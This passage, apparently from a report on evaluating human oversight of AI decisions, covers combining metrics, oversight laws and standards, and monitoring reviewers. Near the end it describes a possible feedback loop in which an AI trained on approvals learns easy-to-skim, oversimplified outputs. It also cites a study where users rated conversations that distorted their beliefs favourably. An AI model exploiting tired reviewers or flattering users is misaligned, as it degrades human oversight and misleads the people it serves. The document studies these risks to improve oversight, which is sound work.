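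Using ranks doesn't prevent reversals either. The OECD handbook gives an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which seven indicators rank four countries and each country gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If d is removed, and a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, c wins with 8 points, followed by b with 7 and a with 6. Removing d reversed the order of the other three, even though d ranked below a on every indicator.

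*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with real AI benchmarks. It compares language models on 57 subjects by accuracy, speed and length of output. When models were ranked by their average position across these measures, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the subjects. Comparing models two at a time, and preferring the one that wins on more measures, avoids that problem but can produce a circle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Such circles occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

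Behind these failures is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose that at least two measures each rank at least three options. Arrow proved that no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every measure prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
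- The order of two options depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always decides the outcome.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that the theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, while real measures often follow a pattern. For example, voting on pairs gives a consistent order if the options can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one option highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. With three options, it requires that at least one is never ranked last. P, Q and R each rank last on some measure, so the lender has no guarantee of a consistent order. Including the catch rate in the vote would produce a clear winner, since Q would beat both P and R by 3 to 2. But then one extra measure would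 have decided the result, and the vote would ignore the size of the differences.

### Limiting how far a strength can offset a failure

In a weighted sum, a good enough result on one measure can make up for any failure on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes this harder. With $n$ equally weighted measures it is

$$\left(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores by one point would increase its geometric mean by 19%, compared with 4% for a one-point rise in one of the second country's scores. With a geometric mean, an organisation therefore gains more from improving its weakest score than from an equal improvement elsewhere.

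The geometric mean doesn't work on the lender's min-max scores. Each design is worst on at least one measure and scores zero there, so all three geometric means are zero. On the raw percentages, the geometric means are 76.1 for P, 76.4 for Q and 72.0 for R, which puts the designs in the same order as the ordinary averages. A geometric mean also only reduces how far high scores can offset low ones, since a high score on one measure can still make up for any score above zero on another.

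The lender can avoid the need for weights by setting floors, which are minimum standards that a system must meet whatever its other scores. If the lender requires an accuracy of at least 84%, a gap of at most 15 points and a catch rate of at least 40%, P and R fail on both the gap and the catch rate, and only Q is left.

However, Q's accuracy of 84% exactly meets the floor and is below the 85.0% that the AI achieves alone. The AI alone also has a smaller gap, 10 points against Q's 12. It would pass the first two floors, so only the catch rate floor rules it out. The lender should therefore include the AI alone among its options and have a reason for the catch rate floor, such as protection against malfunctions.

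Strict priority goes further than floors. The lender ranks the measures by importance, picks the design that does best on the first, and looks at the next only to break a tie. If accuracy comes first, R wins. It would still win if it were ahead by only 0.1 points and caught none of the AI's errors, so strict priority is rarely sensible when measurements are continuous and uncertain.

Treating small differences as ties can produce a circle in which every design loses to another. Suppose the lender counts accuracies within 1.5 points of each other as tied and breaks ties with the prediction test. Q ties with P on accuracy and beats it on prediction. P ties with R on accuracy and beats it on prediction. But R beats Q because it is 2.4 points more accurate.

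### Putting a price on everything

A cost model converts each consequence into one unit, usually money, and adds them up. It is a weighted sum with weights taken from real-world values, and it is the best method when real prices exist. Per 1,000 applications, Q makes 160 wrong decisions and R makes 136. If a wrong decision costs the lender $2,000 on average (a simplification, since bad loans usually cost more than lost customers), choosing Q costs $48,000 more. The lender can then decide whether a gap 4 points smaller and officers who understand the AI's weaknesses are worth that much.

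In the model, Q's officers correct about 68 of the AI's 150 errors but change about 78 right decisions to wrong ones, while R's correct 41 and spoil 27. Q's higher catch rate becomes an advantage when the AI breaks down. If a fault made half of the AI's outputs wrong and the officers' habits stayed the same, about 68% of decisions would be right with Q, 62% with R and 50% with no reviewer. Because Q is less accurate in everyday use, it would be more accurate overall than the AI alone only if such faults affected more than about 5% of applications, and more accurate than R only if they affected more than about 29%. Protection against faults is therefore a fair reason to prefer Q to having no reviewers but a weak reason to prefer it to R, so the case for Q over R has to rest mainly on fairness.

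Money is less useful for measuring consequences that have no price. The lender could enter a figure for each wrongly rejected applicant in group B, but that figure would be a moral judgement expressed in dollars. The lender's cost model will also tend to leave out costs to other people, such as a rejected applicant's lost chance to open a shop.

### Who should set the weights and floors

Weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, as the OECD handbook says, and that includes equal weights. The handbook describes several ways to get weights from people. In a budget allocation, each person divides a fixed number of points among the measures, which works for up to about ten or twelve measures. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people compare measures in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other. In conjoint analysis, people choose between alternatives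 that each combine results on all the measures, and a statistical model infers from their choices how much of one measure they would trade for another.

Suppose the lender asks three groups to allocate 100 points each.

| | Accuracy | Gap | Prediction test | Usability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 25 | 15 | 20 | 40 | P |
| Applicants | 25 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Q |
| Managers | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | R |

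Averaging the three budgets makes R the winner. That is a reasonable compromise in one respect, because R is the second choice of both officers and applicants. But a report that gave only the average weights would not show that each group wanted a different design.

If the lender asks these groups how important accuracy is, they will usually say "very". But a weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate, not a measure of importance, a point made repeatedly in the handbook. The lender should instead ask something like "How many points on the prediction test would you give up for one more point of accuracy?" Conjoint analysis comes closest to this, but it needs many respondents.

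Some statistical methods set the weights without asking anyone. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each option the weights that make it look best. P, Q and R each lead on at least one measure, so all three would get the top score. Factor analysis derives weights from how the measures vary together, which is not evidence of what applicants deserve.

Floors are a different kind of judgement, because nobody may trade them away. The people a failure would hurt should have the most say in setting them, which means applicants for the limit on the gap and officers for the minimum for usability. Nobody who supplies the AI or earns a bonus from faster decisions should set weights or floors. The lender should fix both before it sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who favoured R could propose a limit of 16 points on the gap instead of 15, and a catch rate floor of 25% instead of 40%, and both would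 sound reasonable.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

An overall score can look more certain than the measurements behind it. With equal weights, R beats Q by 0.01, but Q would win if R's true positive gap were 16.4 points instead of 16.0. With 1,000 applications, the 95% interval for that gap is about 6 points either way, so R and Q are effectively tied.

Floors have the same problem. Q's accuracy has a 95% interval from about 82% to 86%, its gap from about 6 to 18 points, and its catch rate from about 37% to 53%. If the lender wants each interval to lie entirely on the right side of its floor, Q fails all three. The lender would need about 760 AI errors, or around 5,000 applications, to have an 80% chance of confirming that a design with a true catch rate of 45% is above 40%. If a design meets three floors and the lender has an 80% chance of confirming each, the chance of confirming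 all three is only about 51%, assuming the tests are independent.

So the lender has to decide whether a design passes when the evidence is inconclusive. If a floor protects people from serious harm, the lender should require evidence that the design meets it. For a less important floor, such as a minimum usability score, it may be enough that the evidence doesn't show a failure.

For a weighted score, the OECD handbook recommends varying all the uncertain choices at once. The lender could draw a random sample of its test applications with replacement and recalculate every measure. It would then pick weights at random from the range its stakeholders consider defensible, pick one of several scales, and record the winner. After 10,000 repetitions, it would know how often each design wins. Resampling whole applications matters because a decision that lowers accuracy may also widen the gap. The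 lender can also fix one choice at a time, such as the weights, and see how much less the results vary. If most of the variation comes from the weights, more data won't settle which design is best, so the stakeholders have to decide.

The handbook shows how much these choices can matter by ranking 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. With equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth by a weighted sum and sixteenth by a geometric mean. It ranks second by a weighted sum with weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Finland stays in the top three under every method of combining the indicators, so its position is more meaningful.

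### Counting one thing twice

If two measures in a sum reflect the same thing, that thing gets double weight. The usual check is to look for high correlations between measures, but the OECD handbook warns against relying on them. In one index of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but arguably measured different things. Evaluators therefore also have to consider what each measure covers.

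Measures of human-in-the-loop systems are often algebraically related, so an average can count the same quantity more than once. Lee's outcome measures include the team's accuracy, its gain over the reviewer, its gain over the AI, and "regret", which is the oracle ceiling minus the team's accuracy. When designs share the same AI and the same unaided reviewers, these four differ only by constants and, for regret, a reversed sign, so averaging them would count accuracy four times. Similarly, the reliance slope is the catch rate minus the false override rate. The framework of Fragiadakis and colleagues lists the "learning curve" under goals and again under several parts of task allocation, so an average over all the entries would count it repeatedly.

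Using more measures for one concern than for another can also distort the weights. If the lender used four measures of satisfaction and one of fairness, and weighted all five equally, satisfaction would get 80% of the total weight. The lender should divide the weight between concerns first, and then between the measures within each concern.

The lender can set a minimum catch rate and include accuracy in the score without double counting, because the minimum adds nothing to the score.

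### Is a single score worth having?

The best argument for a single score is that the lender has to choose one screen anyway. Choosing Q over R means accepting 24 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications in return for other benefits. A manager who picks Q from the table makes that trade without stating how much weight each measure got. A formula fixed in advance lets others check the trade and apply it in every branch, and it lets the lender compare this year with last year. It also makes it harder to single out whichever measure looks good. The OECD handbook adds that people find one number easier to follow than many separate trends.

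However, a single score can hide a serious failure. With satisfaction counted double, P clearly scores highest, although its reviewers miss 79% of the AI's errors and its gap is the widest. A score also becomes a target. On the fixed scales above, ten extra points of usability are worth as much as 1.5 points of accuracy, so a team under pressure to improve the total could make the screen more pleasant and report progress even though accuracy had fallen by a point.

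I think the argument about hidden failures is stronger when the people harmed have no part in the decision, as with loan applicants. The argument from forced choice shows that the lender must make trade-offs, but not that everything should be open to trade. Setting floors and using a limited score above them keeps most of the benefits of both approaches.

### A recommended order

1. List what each measure is for, and keep one main measure for each concern. Include the AI alone and the reviewer alone among the options.
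2. Before collecting results, agree on the floors with the people whom a failure would harm, and decide how strong the evidence must be.
3. Remove the options that fail a floor, then any that another option dominates. If nothing is left, improve the designs or collect more data before lowering a floor.
4. If several options remain, put a price on the consequences that have one, and state the other differences in plain numbers, such as wrongly rejected applicants per 1,000.
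5. If the choice is still unclear, calculate a weighted score on fixed scales, with weights set in advance. Repeat it with other defensible weights and report how often the winner changes.
6. Publish the full table with the decision and the reasons for it.

For the lender this leads to Q, provisionally, until a larger test confirms that it meets the floors.

This order would be wrong in some situations. If nearly all the consequences have a price and fall on the organisation itself, as when a firm checks its own invoices, a cost model alone is simpler and better. An agency that ranks hundreds of tools every month may need a single score to decide which ones to examine more closely. Arbitrary floors also do harm when a good option narrowly misses one. A design with 90% accuracy, a gap of 4 points and a catch rate of 39% would fail the lender's third floor, and the lender would install Q instead.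 The lender should then reconsider the floor publicly, with the same people who set it. If the current system is doing serious harm, waiting for a design that passes every floor may be worse than adopting one that fails a floor but is clearly better than the current system.

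## What laws and standards require to be shown

Several laws require human oversight of AI decisions or restrict fully automated ones, but few require evidence that human reviewers catch errors. The main exception is medicine, where developers often have to test how well doctors read scans with and without the AI.

| Instrument | Measure it names | What it applies to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
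| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy, by metrics the provider chooses | The AI | An "appropriate" level |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | The reviewer | None |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | None | The reviewer's influence on the decision | Not "solely" automated |
| UK data protection law | None | The reviewer's influence on the decision | "Meaningful" involvement |
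| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rate ratio | The hiring tool | None |
| US rules for AI that helps doctors read scans | Diagnostic accuracy | Doctors with and without the AI, and the AI alone | Usually a gain over unaided doctors |
| NIST and ISO frameworks | The organisation's own | The oversight process | None |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it. If the fictional lender operated in the EU and bought its AI, the seller would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

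Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires the provider to state that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. But *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of 37 UK and EU policy documents, finds that the Act leaves important choices of metric and threshold to the provider. For uses such as credit and hiring, the provider also assesses its own compliance. A provider could truthfully declare 85% accuracy for the lender's AI, and the lender would still not know how accurate its officers' decisions would be when using it.

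Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies a measure of how well these people do the job. The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

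Article 9 also requires testing to ensure compliance with the Act's other technical requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. A regulator could therefore argue that providers already have to test whether oversight works, though providers would still choose the test.

A requirement to review uncertain outputs can also lead to very different amounts of review. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into topics, using eight set-ups that were all 68% to 70% accurate. A rule that referred every output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have referred 41.0% of outputs in one set-up and 0.9% in another. An organisation using either set-up could claim that people review all its uncertain outputs. Some of the difference may come from how the software extracted the scores, because in some set-ups it could read them before the model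 reached its final answer.

### Later dates and missing standards

The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the supporting standards were late. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

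Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installed its AI in November 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to meet the requirements.

The amendments left the articles on transparency, oversight and accuracy unchanged but weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to support its development and don't have to guarantee any specific level. Another change allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias. This could help a lender that lacks the data to compare groups, but the law doesn't require it to do so.

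Standards could specify what Article 14 leaves open. If a system meets a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised), the law presumes it complies with the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

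The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments on it until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft isn't specific to any sector, according to the scope statement published by ISS, the Serbian standards body (*prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). A general standard is unlikely to set a single catch rate for both radiologists and loan officers, but it could require providers to measure the rate.

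CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets a standard skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The committee then deals with any comments on the draft in the next version.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The article doesn't cover decisions in which a human reviewer is genuinely involved, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

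Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Having a person at the lender approve the decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The court set no numerical threshold for how much a lender can rely on the score.

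The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, with safeguards. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", but gives no figure for how much involvement is meaningful. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

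The agreement rate is a reasonable place to start, but a high rate could reflect either rubber-stamping or a system that is usually right. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation 95% of the time. The fictional lender's officers agree with their AI 93.8% of the time. The lender could learn more by giving officers some old applications with the AI's output reversed. If most of their decisions reversed too, the officers would be contributing little.

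The EDPS paper lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that are often false, but it does not interpret the law. Evaluators can test most of these assumptions with measures from earlier sections.

| False or unsafe assumption | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | Accuracy on unusual cases |
| It will hand atypical cases to a person | Share of unusual test cases it refers |
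| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Catch rate with and without the AI's advice |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Share of decisions that change when the advice is reversed |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | Share of overrides that managers block or reverse |
| People and machines do better together | Accuracy of the team, the AI alone and the reviewer alone |
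| The reviewer has suitable means to override | Time and success rate in practice overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Catch rate with explanations randomly shown or hidden |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Catch rate with a deliberately degraded AI |
| The reviewer knows what to do | Responses to test cases that need escalation |
| The reviewer is able to do it | Catch rate under a normal workload, including late in a shift |
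| The reviewer has the right intentions | Catch rates for errors that help the company and errors that hurt it |

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A check of the written procedure would still have found a human reviewer with the power to change the result.

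### Audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor examine it each year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

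The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the 80% rule of thumb, so a tool with a ratio of 0.4 can complete the audit. The audit also doesn't have to compare the tool's selections with the recruiters' final decisions. If a similar law covered loans, the fictional lender could publish the AI's ratio of 0.70, even though applicants would receive the team's decisions, which have a ratio of 0.62.

Human involvement can exempt a tool from the law. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Employers can decide for themselves whether their recruiters rely on a tool that heavily. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The study couldn't determine how many of the other employers were breaking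 the law and how many were exempt.

### Reader studies in medicine

For many software products that mark suspicious areas on medical scans, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules call for results for the software alone and evidence that it improves doctors' performance. Developers usually provide that evidence through a reader study, in which several doctors each read the same scans with and without the AI. If the two readings are in separate sessions, a gap of several weeks makes it harder for doctors to remember the scans.

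A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a doctor rates a randomly chosen scan with disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. The developer specifies the main measure and the analysis in advance, and usually has to show a statistically significant gain over unaided reading. The FDA does not set the same minimum gain for all products.

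The analysis has to allow for differences between doctors as well as between scans. If the benefit of the AI varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the average benefit for a study of ten doctors is at least

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95 \text{ points}$$

however many scans they read.

Reader studies come much closer than Local Law 144 to testing the final decision, but a team can do well in one while catching few of the AI's errors. The fictional lender's team is right 85.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for its unaided reviewer. The lender would probably pass a test that required a gain over the unaided reviewer, even though its officers miss 79% of the AI's errors. Regulators could require developers to report results separately for the scans the AI gets wrong. Many reader studies also use a much higher share of diseased scans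 than doctors normally see, and the doctors know they are in a study.

### NIST and ISO guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems. An organisation could follow this wording by testing its reviewers with seeded errors, or just by rereading its procedures once a year.

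ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets them, which shows that it has a system for setting objectives, managing risks and correcting problems, but the standard sets no minimum catch rate. *Better together* reported in 2025 that ISO was also developing ISO/IEC 42105, guidelines on human oversight for all types of organisation.

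### The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may accept the AI's output automatically or trust it too much. This requirement can lead to very different tests.

A document check would look for a warning in the instructions, a notice on the screen, a training course and a list of who attended. Checklists can help organisations collect this evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for developers of recruitment systems. But the fictional lender could have all these documents even though its officers caught only 21% of the AI's errors. In the European Commission's experiment on discriminatory AI, even an explicit warning didn't stop professionals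 from following biased advice.

A performance test would measure whether the training changes decisions. Suppose the lender has 50 officers and randomly chooses 25 to take the course first. Every officer then reviews 60 old applications, of which the AI got 20 wrong and 40 right.

| | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 105 of 500 (21%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Right outputs spoiled | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | 86 of 1,000 (8.6%) |

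The catch rate rises by 15 percentage points. If the correlation between decisions by the same officer is 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24 points, so the course probably changed behaviour. But the officers' sensitivity is about 1.0 in both groups, so the course made them more willing to object without making them better at recognising errors.

If these rates held for 1,000 ordinary applications, officers who had taken the course would correct 54 errors and override 73 correct decisions. The team would make 831 correct decisions instead of 852. The course would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about twice as much harm as a wrongly overridden decision. A performance test therefore needs a limit on the false override rate as well as a minimum catch rate.

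A provider could plausibly argue that the AI Act requires awareness of automation bias, not better decisions, and that a short quiz measures awareness directly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions how anyone could enforce the awareness duty, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider can write a warning about the bias, but the lender decides how many files an officer must review in a day.

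### Whether the law should require tests of reviewers

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was a proposal, argued that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems go on sale. It said that nobody should deploy a system in that form if oversight couldn't prevent its biases. The EDPS goes less far, calling for standard metrics of oversight performance and warning that without them oversight "risks becoming a mere procedural formality".

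The best argument for mandatory tests is that paperwork doesn't show whether review is good or bad. Robodebt and the Polish employment service both had staff who were formally responsible for checking the output. A law that allows riskier systems because a person will catch their mistakes can reasonably require evidence that the person does.

The time required is a serious objection. At half an hour per file, the lender's test would take 1,500 hours, enough to review 3,000 real applications. A lender with three officers would spend less time on the test but learn much less from it. If the officers caught 13 of 60 errors, the 95% interval for the share caught would run from about 13% to 34%, even if every decision were independent. Small organisations would need to pool their results or rely on the provider's tests.

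The provider's tests may not show how well the lender's own staff catch errors. The provider's volunteers may have plenty of time and no sales targets, so they could catch far more. Testing at the lender avoids this problem, but the result may become outdated when the provider updates the AI or the lender changes its officers' workload.

Organisations could also game the tests by using obvious errors, entering only their best officers or announcing the test a week in advance. A regulator could make this harder by supplying secret test files and choosing the officers at random, though it would need to prepare realistic files for every kind of decision. Test scores might also give managers a new way to blame individual reviewers. The EDPS warns that organisations tend to blame the operator when the real causes include poor design and excessive workloads.

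A fixed pass mark would be premature for most uses, because there is little evidence about what catch rate well-supported reviewers can achieve. It could also measure the AI's accuracy instead of how well reviewers catch its errors. Yorke describes UK testing guidance that uses an example threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being acceptable. If "acceptable" meant correct, the lender's AI would pass with 85.0% even if its officers approved every output without reading it.

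A better first step would be to require providers to run reader studies, and large deployers to test their own reviewers and publish the catch rate and false override rate. Regulators could set minimums once they had results from many organisations. They would also need the power to inspect the tests and decide who is covered, because Local Law 144 largely let employers decide whether they were covered, and few published anything.

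## Measuring a system in use

A test at launch measures one version of the AI with one group of reviewers and one mix of cases. Its result becomes less reliable as any of these change.

A change in the mix of cases can change the result even if nobody gets better or worse at judging them. At the fictional lender, the team is right 89.0% of the time in group A and 79.5% in group B, while the AI alone is right 87.0% and 82.0% of the time. If group B grew from 40% to 70% of applicants, the team's accuracy would fall from 85.2% to about 82.4% and the AI's from 85.0% to 83.5%, so the reviewer would lower overall accuracy instead of raising it slightly.

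An update that improves the AI can have the same effect. Suppose a new version makes 80 errors per 1,000 applications instead of 150, while the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate stay the same. The reviewer would correct 17 errors and overturn 32 right decisions, so the team would make 905 right decisions, compared with 920 for the AI alone. The new version may also make different kinds of errors, which the reviewer hasn't learned to look for.

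Reviewers change too, sometimes within hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test compared different people rather than following the same people as they tired.

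### A monitoring plan

The lender can start with the log it keeps for audits. To detect tiredness, it should add each file's position in the officer's shift, the time spent on it and any requests for more information. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for three warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, officers disagree with the AI less often as their shift goes on, and they stop asking questions when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves that reviews have got worse, since officers also disagree less when the AI improves.

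A reasonable plan for the lender would combine the log with regular tests.

| When | What the lender does | What triggers a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Log decisions, review times, overrides and requests for information | A measure stays outside its usual range for two weeks |
| Monthly | Re-review a random 5% of accepted AI outputs, and all overrides | The rate of missed errors is clearly above its launch level |
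| Quarterly | Test officers with seeded errors and pool the results | The catch rate falls below its floor |
| Twice a year | Have officers decide old applications without the AI | Unaided accuracy falls clearly below its launch level |
| Yearly | Compare the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the team again | The team no longer meets the original success criterion |
| Before a change | Test a new AI version, review screen or type of loan on old applications | The change itself |

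A large increase in workload should also trigger a new evaluation, even if the software stays the same. The lender should set the triggers in advance and allow for false alarms. If it checks ten measures every month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about six false alarms a year. It could respond to a single alarm by taking a larger sample and start a full evaluation only if the problem persists.

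### What a 5% sample can show

Suppose the lender handles 1,000 applications a month. Its reviewers accept the AI's output in 938 of them, and 118 of those outputs are wrong, so the rate of missed errors is 12.6%. A random 5% sample of the accepted outputs would contain 47 cases, about 6 of them wrong. The 95% interval for the rate would run from about 6% to 25%, too wide to detect anything but a very large change. After a year, the sample would contain about 563 cases and 71 missed errors, and the interval would narrow to about 10% to 16%.

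Precision depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample, not on the percentage sampled. A lender with 100,000 applications a month would re-review about 4,690 and know the error rate to within about one percentage point. A small lender with a very accurate AI may find no errors in its sample. The upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a month with no errors in 47 cases shows only that the rate is probably below about 6%.

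The lender can combine this sample with its re-reviewed overrides to estimate the catch rate on real errors. In a year, reviewers would correct 384 errors and, judging by the sample, miss between about 1,140 and 1,760. The catch rate is therefore between about 18% and 25%. A test with seeded errors would probably overstate this rate.

Second reviewers shouldn't see the AI's output or the first decision, since either could lead them to repeat the same mistake. But they will make mistakes of their own. If they flag a share $s$ of the wrong outputs and a share $f$ of the right ones, then

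$$\text{true rate of missed errors} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

With $s$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, they would flag about 14.5% of the sample, and the formula gives a true rate of about 13%. The lender can estimate $s$ and $f$ by mixing in old applications with known outcomes. A small panel of experienced officers would be a better second reviewer than one ordinary officer working alone. The lender's unaided reviewer disagrees with 17.6% of the AI's correct outputs, which would produce about 87 false flags in the yearly sample, more than the number of real missed errors.

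### When a measure becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happened with throughput in Robodebt, a documented case in which many staff with volume targets processed debt notices without proper review.

Throughput targets discourage overrides because disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. A loan officer might need 15 minutes to accept an output and 45 to investigate and override one. With a target of 32 files in an eight-hour day, each override would put the officer two files behind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A lender that needs throughput figures to plan staffing could collect them for whole teams and allow extra time for overrides.

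Override quotas have the opposite problem. They are less well documented than volume targets, but a manager worried about rubber-stamping could easily introduce one, especially if a regulator treats high agreement as a warning sign. Suppose the lender told its reviewer to override 15% of outputs, to match the AI's error rate. A reviewer whose sensitivity didn't change would meet the quota by overriding on weaker evidence. They would catch about 60 errors instead of 32 but wrongly override about 89 correct outputs instead of 30, and correct final decisions would fall from 852 to 821. The lender can avoid this by checking whether overrides were correct instead of counting them.

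Making user satisfaction a target favours the outputs that are easiest to approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. Some users' beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality, but those users still rated the conversations favourably.

The effect could grow if developers train an AI on its users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves a plan without reading it closely, and the training process counts the approval as a success. The AI may then learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but haven't measured it in a deployed system. They say developers should train on approvals only if they check them against independent measures of oversight quality. The lender, for example, could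 use only decisions that second reviewers have confirmed.

Monitoring data can also become a target. If the lender set a minimum review time, officers could leave files open while they did something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Keeping individual figures out of decisions about pay would reduce both problems.

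### Loss of skill

People who rely on an AI may get worse at the task, and then at noticing the AI's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of records from four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

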